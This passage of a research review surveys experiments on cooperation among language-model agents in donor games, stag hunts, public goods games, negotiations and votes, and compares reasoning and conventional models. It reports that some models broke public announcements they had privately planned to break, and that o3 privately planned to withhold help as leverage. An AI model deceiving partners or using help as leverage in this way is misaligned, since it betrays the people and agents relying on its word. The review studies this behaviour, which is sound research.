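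In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did not let agents choose their partners. They used a version of the donor game in which no two agents meet twice and players alternate between giving and receiving. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, but the recipient can post a public message about it.

The condition for cooperation is easy to derive. A player who always gives, in a population that gives only to players with a clean record, pays the cost c now, receives the benefit b in the next round, and so on. With γ as the weight on each following round, this is worth

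(−c + γb) / (1 − γ²).

A player who refuses to give gets a bad record, receives nothing afterwards and ends with 0. Giving is therefore worthwhile when γ, the weight on future payoffs, is at least c / b, the cost of giving divided by its benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, γ must be at least one half. This holds only if messages are honest and the game has no known last round. If nobody outside a pair learns what happened, a selfish player should never give. Even with public messages, universal refusal remains an equilibrium.

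Without gossip, the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 36 per cent. Zhu and colleagues then added a gossip system in which the recipient chooses one of five tones, from approving to harshly critical, and explains its judgement. They report that gossip consistently raised cooperation across eight models and in other kinds of game, including a simulated market. Agents gradually shut out persistent defectors and could discount false messages by checking them against their own experience.

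Zhu and colleagues also found that a simple good-or-bad signal couldn't fully replace written gossip. Their agents saw other players' judgements of past moves, while CoopEval's agents saw accurate logs of the moves themselves and did poorly. A judgement can mark a defection as deserved, which a model has to work out for itself from a raw log. This may explain the different results, but the studies use different games and mostly different models, so testing it would require giving the same agents both kinds of record.

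## Whether talking makes groups cooperate

The gossip in Zhu and colleagues' donor game was about what other players had already done. Players can also talk about what they will do next. This might help a group cooperate, because players can agree on a plan and promise to keep to it. But it might not, because players can break their promises without penalty, and agreement is harder to reach when more players have to consent.

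### When a free message is believable

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* includes a four-player stag hunt in which each player earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a rabbit instead, the stag hunters get nothing and each rabbit hunter gets 3. If a player announces that it will hunt the stag, and the others believe it and do the same, the player earns 10 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. A player who plans to hunt rabbits earns 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. The others can therefore believe the announcement.

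Such announcements matter more in larger groups. If each of the other players hunts the stag with probability p, a player in a group of N should join them when

10 × pᴺ⁻¹ ≥ 3.

In a pair, p needs to be only 0.3, but it must be at least 0.67 with four players and at least 0.87 with ten. Without talking, a player must be much more confident in each of the others as the group grows, even though nobody is tempted to exploit anyone.

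In a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 points by persuading the partner to cooperate, whether the player intends to defect (3 instead of 1) or cooperate (2 instead of 0). Both kinds of player have the same reason to promise cooperation, so the partner can't tell from the promise which kind sent it.

In a repeated game, however, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium alongside steady defection. If both players prefer the cooperative equilibrium, they can use messages to settle on it. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) cites older theoretical work in which talk also helps groups of several players choose between equilibria.

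### One sentence before each move

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired copies of the same small model in four games with different incentives. The two copies chose between moves A and B for ten rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In half of the pairs, each player first wrote a one-sentence message and read the other's before moving. The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business deal or an environmental problem, and ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game, description and message condition.

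All four games use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players do best together if both choose A. In the prisoner's dilemma, B always earns more. In snowdrift, B earns more against A, but A earns more against B. In the stag hunt, the best move is to match the partner. In harmony, A always earns more, so cooperating is in each player's own interest. The table shows how often each model chose A with and without messages.

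| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% → 91% | 50% → 92% | 48% → 92% | 50% → 94% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% → 76% | 50% → 81% | 57% → 86% | 53% → 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% → 82% | 70% → 82% | 91% → 92% | 93% → 94% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% → 80% | 77% → 83% | 87% → 86% | 86% → 86% |
| *Average* | 59% → 82% | 62% → 84% | 71% → 89% | 70% → 90% |

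The harmony column shows that much of this improvement has little to do with resolving a dilemma. Cooperating is always the better move in harmony, yet Qwen gained 44 points there, almost as much as the 47 it gained in the prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, Qwen and Granite mostly alternated between A and B regardless of the incentives. In 591 of 600 harmony pairs without messages, both Qwen players switched moves after every round. Messages largely stopped the alternation. Across all the games, players changed their move between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them, which Lorè and colleagues present as their main result. They suggest that the models may avoid repeating their last answer, but they didn't test that explanation.

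Gemma and Falcon alternated much less, so their results better show how talk affects cooperation. Messages raised their cooperation by about 10 points in the prisoner's dilemma and had no clear effect in the stag hunt. These results don't necessarily contradict the theory. Both models already cooperated about 90 per cent of the time in the stag hunt without messages, which left little room for improvement. The prisoner's dilemma was repeated without a known end, and in such games talk can help in theory.

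The researchers also replayed rounds from finished games with a different message in the prompt and measured how likely the model was to switch moves. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that likelihood by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. An irrelevant text, which included the facts that the sky is blue and squares have four sides, lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant text lowered it as much as the real message did. So part of the effect comes from having any extra text before the move. The content also matters, because all four models became less steady when the prompt presented the irrelevant text as the partner's message.

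These replays measure only the immediate effect of one message, and the effect over a whole game was far larger for Qwen and Granite. But comparing games with and without messages doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from what the players say. The same doubt applies to Chupilkin's security game, where most of the drop in wars came before any player had read a message.

### One word among four players

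Madmoun and Lahlou let each player broadcast one word before each round of their four-player stag hunt. When the players were four different models, messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent. In groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperation rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. The most common word was "stag", which made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" were less effective.

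This is the clearest case of talk helping a group, and theory predicts the largest benefit here. The prompt may have added to the effect, because it told players to send a message that would help them coordinate with others. The size of the effect is also a little uncertain, because the cooperation rate with messages may have changed between versions. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) cites it as 48.3 per cent.

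Some models can coordinate without messages. Tewolde and colleagues' models earned nearly the maximum in their stag hunt without talking. Madmoun and Lahlou's models, which failed completely without messages, were mostly older, and they lost the stag if even one of the four players hunted rabbit.

### When contributing costs something

The same four models also played the public goods game with punishment that Madmoun and Lahlou used to test their strategic lessons. Each player receives 20 tokens a round. The researchers tried two multipliers, with and without messages.

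| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With four players and a multiplier of 4.0, the game is not a social dilemma, so the 100 per cent contribution rate doesn't show that talk can solve one in a group. The marginal per-capita return is 4.0 / 4 = 1, which means a player who contributes a token gets the whole token back, and each of the other three gets one as well. The player loses nothing by contributing, even if everyone else free-rides. Madmoun and Lahlou also report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview went from contributing nothing to contributing everything once they could talk, but they tested these models only at this multiplier.

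At 1.6, the return is 0.4, so each token contributed costs its giver 0.6. Here talk raised contributions by 23 percentage points, yet the average payoff fell by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. As with the strategic lessons, though, only punishment can bring the average below the 200 tokens that players would keep by contributing nothing. If players contributed 71 per cent of their tokens for ten rounds, each would have earned

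10 × (20 + 0.6 × 14.2) ≈ 285

before punishment, so punishment cost each player about 158 tokens on average. The same calculation without messages gives a loss of about 73.

However, the payoffs at the higher multiplier cast doubt on that explanation. Four players who contribute everything earn 80 tokens each per round, or 800 over ten rounds, not 480. To end with 480, each would have had to lose 320 tokens to punishment despite everyone contributing fully. Six rounds without punishment would give exactly 480. If the games with messages did last six rounds and the silent ones ten, then players at the lower multiplier earned 21.3 tokens a round with messages and 18.4 without, so talking raised payoffs rather than lowering them. This is a guess, because the paper describes all of these games as lasting ten rounds. The rise in contributions is more reliable than either payoff comparison.

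### Whether models keep their promises

A promise to contribute helps a group only if players keep it, and a single broken promise can hurt everyone who relied on it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models keep their word in six repeated group games. In each of ten rounds, a player writes a private plan, makes a public announcement, and then moves. When a player broke its announcement, it had usually planned to do so. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan contained the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time.

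The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models also acted as though announcements were binding, while others did not. When Shi and colleagues put both kinds in the same group, payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Testing a group of copies of one model wouldn't reveal this problem, because they would all treat announcements the same way.

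Some broken promises look more like confusion. *From Apology to Action* (2026) prints exchanges from two-player games in which a model apologises for a defection or proposes to cooperate. In one, Claude suggests that both players choose the cooperative option, then defects while its partner cooperates. In another, it describes mutual defection as cooperation. Other exchanges end in mutual cooperation as promised. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often each outcome happens.

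### Reaching a shared plan by conversation

Players can't agree on how to divide resources by exchanging a single word. In Yao and colleagues' negotiation game, two players buy resources such as wood and stone from a shared pool. Each has private projects that require particular combinations of resources and give different rewards. Each player can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool contains, both earn nothing. A game has four rounds.

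The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in every pairing. They varied how much the players' goals conflicted, measured by the ratio of the best joint reward to the total the two could earn if each had the pool to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both players can get everything they want, and at 0.5 they can get only half of that total between them. The table shows the players' average reward as a share of the best possible joint reward, and how often they avoided asking for too much. The figures for games without talk come from pairs of copies of the same model.

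| Compatibility of goals | Reward without talk | Reward with talk | Rounds within supply, no talk | Rounds within supply, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 63% | 22% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 75% | 33% | 81% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 87% | 62% | 91% |

Talking helped most where goals conflicted, but the players still fell well short of the best possible result. The researchers had kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it knew both players' projects, so the shortfall didn't come from an inability to find the best plan.

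Some failures came from agreements that the players didn't carry out. Another model labelled the transcripts and found an abandoned agreement in 17 per cent of all rounds and in 42 per cent of the rounds where the players asked for too much, though its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. Sometimes the player who had proposed a split calculated a new one when it was time to buy, apparently without checking its proposal. In other cases, the partner accepted a compromise and the player who had proposed it then returned to a plan that paid it more. Only the second behaviour resembles defection, and Yao and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate the two.

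Giving both players full information didn't fix this. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, the prompt revealed both sets of projects at the start. The players made excessive requests less often, but they still abandoned agreements in 13.8 per cent of rounds, down only slightly from 14.8 per cent. They also became more likely to repeat a poor plan, perhaps because they settled on one early and saw no reason to reopen the discussion.

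In half of the games, the researchers erased one player's memory after every round, so the other was effectively playing with a newcomer. The share of rounds with the best possible joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, while Claude did slightly better. Claude usually kept talking until it reached the message limit, which may have made up for the lost history. When goals were fully compatible, Qwen also did better with a newcomer, because starting afresh stopped it from repeating a poor split. These effects are small compared with those found by Tewolde and colleagues, where changing partners halved cooperation. But in this game, a player who asks for too much usually harms itself too, so the threat of future retaliation is less necessary.

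Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of copies. Where goals conflicted most, Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 80 per cent of the best joint reward, compared with 64 and 68 per cent when each played its own copy. Self-play therefore doesn't always overstate models' abilities, at least in negotiation.

### A vote among five

In a group negotiation, a deal may need several players to accept it. If each player independently accepts a reasonable offer with probability 0.8, an offer to one partner succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while one that needs three acceptances succeeds about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³).

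In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied five players who negotiate over projects such as a drone delivery service. Each project has five issues with four options each, making 1,024 possible packages. A package passes with four of the five votes. One player secretly wants no deal, so the four honest players usually all have to agree. In every game, between seven and ten packages give each honest player at least its minimum. The same five play 20 games in a row, each lasting up to 15 rounds of proposals, public explanations and votes. After each game, players score how much they trust one another, and they carry only these scores into the next game.

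The players quickly worked out who was obstructing. In the main setting, where two honest players were prompted to be hard bargainers, the players gave the obstructor the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. The table shows how often the group reached agreement. The ranges cover three methods of calculating trust, and "advice" means the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

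| Model and setting | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47% | 47–53% | 45–51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 37% | 43–49% | 43–53% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 42% | 41–47% | 51–54% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 46% | 36–45% | 58–69% |

Scores alone didn't reliably raise agreement. To test whether the scores were poor or the models used them badly, Sarker and colleagues reused the scores Grok had formed without advice and added only the advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Replacing the scores with random numbers while keeping the advice didn't reliably improve agreement compared with having no scores, so the models needed both the information and the instruction to use it.

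Many deals failed by one vote. An honest player proposed a package that every honest player could accept, but the obstructor rejected it, and so did one hard bargainer who was holding out for more. In games with two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90 per cent of Gemini's failures with trust scores and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The hard bargainer usually knew who the obstructor was, but noticed in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the obstructor's opposition made its own vote decisive. Some voters reasoned that the obstructor's vote would defeat the deal anyway, although a deal can survive one rejection.

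Part of this failure comes from the prompt, which told hard bargainers to aim above their minimum and to give way only after evidence that they couldn't get more. The failure also depends on the model. In games without trust scores, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a deal 94.5 per cent of the time, and almost never accepted less than its minimum to get one. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok because those models had room to improve. Their results show that five-way talks can fail even when a good deal exists, but not that language models generally fail at them.

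### Compromises that never reached a vote

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, looked at an earlier step, the choice of which deal to put to the vote. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represent a group and try to get it the best payoff. One representative publicly requests a plan, another chooses the only offer, and all three vote. If anyone votes no, everybody gets a fallback payoff. One game had these options:

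| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting party vetoed the offer, under which it would have lost 9 points, and all three parties ended with the fallback. In this game, as in all 60, it had asked for a plan that would have left everyone better off, but someone who saw only the votes would conclude that it had blocked the deal. The proposer could have earned more from the other compromise than from the requested plan.

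The proposer offered a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of the 60 games, even though the prompt reminded it that the offer needed three yes votes. Picking one of the four plans at random would have done so about 30 times. In a matched set of games, Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, a simple count based on the others' payoffs, and it offered a plan that helped everyone 31 times. The voters, who never saw these counts, accepted every offer that helped everyone and vetoed every offer that would have harmed the requesting party, so the failures came from the proposer's choice of plan.

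Requiring unanimity protected the weaker party but made deals rare. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, the three representatives could exchange proposals before the final offer in 12 games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and every one left some group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. Showing the proposer the messages that came with the other players' proposals had no clear effect on how much it conceded.

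Ali's games are deliberately narrow. The payoffs are public, there is one final offer, and the requesting party in the Qwen games can name a plan but not argue for it. A longer discussion might have led the proposer to the compromise. But the request already contained all the proposer needed to know, and without the counts the proposer followed it only four times.

### Planning, contributing and dividing

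Talk serves a different purpose in each of these situations. When players want the same outcome, a message only has to identify the plan, and one word was enough for four models that had failed completely without messages. When contributing means giving something up, the other players also have to believe the message, which depends on repetition, punishment and whether the models treat announcements as promises. Talk can still raise contributions in this case, but the evidence that it improves welfare is much weaker. Players dividing resources all prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which one, so they have to use what they learn from one another to find an offer that others will accept, and then keep to it.

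Findings about talk between two players are therefore most likely to hold in groups when the players need to agree on a plan that suits everyone. None of the experiments here compares the same game with and without messages in both pairs and larger groups, so they can't show whether talking makes up for the difficulties that extra players add.

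## Whether stronger reasoning makes models free-ride

Much of the evidence that language models cooperate in pairs comes from older models that answer without a long chain of thought, while many of the group experiments use newer ones, so a difference between models can look like an effect of group size. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model from the same company, in both settings. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 two-player prisoner's dilemmas and contributed in 96 of 100 four-player public goods games. The same figures for o1 were 16 and 20. Nearly all of the difference between GPT-4o's result in pairs and o1's result in groups therefore came from the model, although those two results alone would suggest that cooperation collapses in groups.

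### Pairs and groups of four

All these games last one round, and players choose without seeing each other's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can give them all to its partner, who receives twice as many. In the public goods game, each of four players can put 100 points into a pot, which the program doubles and divides equally. Li and Shirado also used a dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none and cannot respond. The prompts don't give the model a goal.

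The table pairs a model without explicit reasoning with a reasoning counterpart from each of four companies.

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated, two players (of 100) | Contributed, four players (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 |
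| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96 | 93 |

The gap in cooperation rates between reasoning and conventional models was about the same in pairs and groups. For OpenAI's models it was 79 percentage points in pairs and 76 in groups, and for Google's it was 93 and 98. A player who cooperates loses 100 points in the pair game but only 50 in the group game, where the player gets back a quarter of the doubled contribution. The smaller loss could explain why DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more in groups, but the other models' cooperation rates barely changed.

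DeepSeek-V3 and Claude don't fit the simple story that reasoning causes defection. DeepSeek-V3 usually defected without reasoning, and Claude kept cooperating with it.

The dictator game results also complicate the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. Keeping all 100 points is obviously the selfish choice, yet the reasoning models gave away between 28 and 42 per cent on average. DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28 per cent in this game, where the partner received exactly what the model gave, but never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where its gift would have doubled. The prisoner's dilemma also differs in that it doesn't allow a partial gift and the partner starts with as much as the model.

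### Asking an older model to think

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't show whether writing out reasoning lowers cooperation, because OpenAI also trained the two models differently. Li and Shirado therefore had GPT-4o reason in a fixed number of steps before playing the four-player game. The model contributed 96 per cent of the time with one step and 33 per cent with fifteen. Most of the drop happened by five or six steps.

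In one example, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The game prompt contained no instruction to pursue self-interest, so the model added that aim while working through the problem.

In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer, then told it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. Its contributions fell by 57.7 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because asking a model to reconsider can imply that its first answer was wrong. A useful control would have been to ask GPT-4o just to answer again, without mentioning outcomes.

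Groups also rely on members who will accept a loss to punish free-riders. Li and Shirado told models that one player had taken points from another, and let them give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But DeepSeek-R1 punished in all 100, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning doesn't consistently make models less willing to enforce a norm.

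### Repeated groups of GPT-4o and o1

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, using every mix of GPT-4o and o1 players, from all GPT-4o to all o1. They ran each mix 100 times. They didn't tell the models beforehand that the game would repeat, but from the second round on, the prompt included the previous result and a statement that they would play again with the same group.

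Groups of only GPT-4o contributed almost all the time, while groups of only o1 contributed about 20 per cent of the time. Each contribution raises the group's total by 100 points, so ten rounds of full contributions would add 4,000. The reported earnings of 3,932 for GPT-4o and 740 for o1 appear to be these gains, since they correspond to contribution rates of 98 and 19 per cent.

In mixed groups, the two models became more alike, as GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate fell from about 57 per cent to below 50. A free-rider always earns 100 points a round more than a contributor in the same group, so o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

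Withholding is dominant only in a single round, so o1 did not simply find the best strategy. In repeated play with four players and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5, grim trigger can sustain full contributions if the continuation probability is at least (1 − 0.5) / (0.5 × 3), or one third. The prompt left future interactions uncertain, so o1 couldn't calculate whether this condition held. Even so, a group of o1 players gained less than a fifth of what was available, and none of its members free-rode successfully.

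GPT-4o's steady contributions here also contrast with its decline in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where the prompt gave it a selfish goal.

### Seven players and a choice of institution

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tests whether models will contribute and also pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chooses between two institutions, each with its own pot. Only members of the sanctioning institution can reward or punish one another after contributing.

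Each player has 20 tokens it can contribute. The program multiplies an institution's pot by 1.6 and shares it among that institution's members. If all seven players join the same institution, a player gets back 1.6 / 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each player has another 20 tokens for the sanctioning stage and keeps any it doesn't spend. Each token spent either adds 1 token to another member's payoff or removes 3. If nobody spends sanctioning tokens, each player ends a round with 52 tokens when all contribute fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

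The experiment is based on one that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people, in which participants gradually moved to the sanctioning institution and contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. The table shows the models' results.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning institution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conventional* | | | | |
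| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| *Reasoning* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

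Every conventional model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. The conventional models raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. However, the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" best describes o1-mini, whose groups gradually stopped contributing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly repeated a moderate contribution, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. The groups of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini alternated between contributing and withholding.

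Average contributions rose with reasoning effort across the three o3-mini results, which is evidence against the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. The trend is tentative because the high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs.

High contributions also didn't guarantee high payoffs. Each token contributed raises the group's total by 0.6 tokens, while rewards leave the total unchanged because the giver loses as much as the recipient gains. Without punishment, the high-effort o3-mini players would have averaged 40 + 0.6 × 12.57 ≈ 47.5 tokens a round. They lost about 10.6 tokens each to punishment and averaged 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more but lost almost nothing to punishment. All the models used rewards more often than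 punishments, whereas people mostly punished.

To check whether the contrast depended on the details of the game, the researchers varied the multiplier, the starting tokens, and the strength and cost of punishment for Llama and o1-mini, running each variation once. Llama always contributed at least 86 per cent of its tokens. o1-mini contributed much less, and only 7 per cent when the multiplier rose to 2.5, although a higher multiplier reduces what a player loses by contributing. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69 to 46 per cent of decisions.

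The prompts in this experiment asked every model, including the conventional ones, for its reasoning, and told it to "reason deeply" when choosing an institution. GPT-4o never contributed 5 tokens or fewer here, even though prompted reasoning had sharply reduced its contributions in Li and Shirado's single-round game. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72 per cent of its tokens in this experiment, but contributed in only 23 of 100 single-round groups. Repetition and sanctions may have given both models reasons to cooperate, so a model's behaviour in one round is a poor guide to its behaviour in a continuing group.

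### Three explanations for defection

One explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the dominant move. GPT-4o's fall from 96 to 33 per cent supports this, because the model and the game stayed the same. But Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o recognised that an action was dominant and still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Reasoning can also lead a model to show restraint. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a common-pool game in which the remaining money doubles each month up to a limit of $120, and one powerful player can take as much as it likes. In the paper's printed examples, GPT-4o mini compared the payoffs for the current round and took $72 of the $78 available. The reasoning model o3 considered how the pool would regrow and left it intact. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did the same.

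Yet o3 looks much less cooperative in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which studies teams where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Explicit plans to withhold help or use it as leverage appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's private thoughts, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 treated the task as a negotiation, even though no selfish move was dominant and unconditional help would have worked better.

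A second explanation is that prompts often tell models to maximise their own points, and reasoning models follow that instruction more faithfully. This may matter in some experiments, but it can't explain the gaps that Li and Shirado or *Corrupted by Reasoning* found, because their prompts didn't set that goal.

Newer models of every kind may also have learned the textbook answer, but a model that recognises a game doesn't necessarily play that way. In one exchange printed in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a player in a two-player public goods game names the game and explains that a self-interested player should contribute nothing. The amounts in the exchange imply that it still contributed $20 of its $100.

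To separate the explanations, researchers need to compare one model with reasoning on and off under the same prompt, once with a selfish goal and once without. Tewolde and colleagues made the comparison with a selfish goal, using Gemini 3 Flash, and the model defected almost every time in single rounds whether reasoning was on or off. With reasoning off, it returned only its decisions, so it didn't need to write out an argument to reach the selfish move.

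This finding favours the explanation that newer models have already learned the answer. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text generated by reasoning models. A model could then learn the answer without working through the reasoning itself. But the finding doesn't show that reasoning never reduces cooperation, because a model that already defects every time can't cooperate any less. It also doesn't show how much the selfish goal contributed.

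Li and Shirado's Claude results partly fill in the missing half of the comparison. Without a selfish goal, switching on extended thinking lowered Claude 3.7's cooperation by only 4 points in pairs and 6 in groups. The largest gaps they found were between models with different training, such as GPT-4o and o1. Reasoning just before choosing clearly changed GPT-4o's answers, but training seems more likely to explain many differences between newer models. A direct test would be to run Gemini 3 Flash in the same single-round games without any stated goal.

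### What models write about their motives

*Corrupted by Reasoning* also looked for the cause in the models' written explanations, which it classified using GPT-4o. In groups that became more cooperative, 91.5 per cent of the explanations for contributions mentioned encouraging cooperation, compared with 28.1 per cent in groups that became less cooperative. Free-riding appeared in 0.1 per cent of these explanations in the more cooperative groups and 28.3 per cent in the less cooperative ones.

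These explanations match the moves, but they may justify a choice rather than cause it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that a model could treat one type of partner differently without clearly mentioning the difference in its written reasoning. The paper recommends testing motives by changing the situation and seeing how the model responds. For the same reason, turning reasoning on and off is a better test of its effect than counting selfish phrases.

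### Recent models in repeated games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison of recent models. It covers 25 models and 38 games, including games for pairs and for groups. The prompt printed in the paper includes the rules, the history and the number of rounds, but no goal.

Affonso's ten cooperation games include prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and a commons dilemma. He tested standard and thinking versions of two models, and reasoning made little difference in either. Claude Haiku 4.5's two versions cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. Reasoning could have lowered these rates, whereas Gemini 3 Flash defected so consistently that its cooperation had little room to fall.

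Which company made a model predicted its cooperation better than whether it reasoned. Across generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, which complicates the OpenAI trend. Newer models therefore don't all defect when the game repeats and the prompt gives no selfish goal.

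Nobody can retaliate after the tenth and last round, so the textbook answer there is to defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round ten. Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may not reason backwards from the end.

Affonso's figures are less useful for comparing pairs with groups. The paper presents the same percentages as prisoner's dilemma rates in one place and as averages over all ten cooperation games in another. Its trial counts are also inconsistent, with 54,560 trials listed for one part of the study but 51,906 in the whole dataset. The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash differs greatly from Li and Shirado's, where the model cooperated almost every time in single rounds without a stated goal. In Affonso's games it cooperated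 only 12.5 per cent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so uncooperative opponents can't explain the difference.

Cooperation can also collapse in a repeated game when models don't reason explicitly. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning switched off cooperated 99 per cent of the time in one dilemma when it saw one past round, but 25 per cent when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated fully at every history length in the same dilemma. Results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers describe the collapses without reasoning as unstable rather than systematic retaliation. *Coopshift* (2026) uses public goods games with three and five players, and according to its title, this memory effect is worsened by post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model after its initial training on text.

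There appears to be no published test of the latest flagship models in repeated group games, with or without reasoning. The newest models Affonso tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each played only one trial per combination of game and opponent, always against fixed strategies. Huynh and colleagues tested some more recent models in groups of six, but these included smaller versions such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

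## Benchmarks for cooperation in groups

Most of the experiments above address one question about a few models. A benchmark is a standard test that others can rerun on new models, so its scores can show whether models are getting better at cooperating in groups. Several benchmarks now place language models in settings where players talk, games last many rounds and resources grow or shrink. But these settings differ from a two-player test in several ways at once, so you can't tell from a low score alone which difference caused it.

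### GovSim and the shared lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a common-pool resource game in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing scenario, they share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish.

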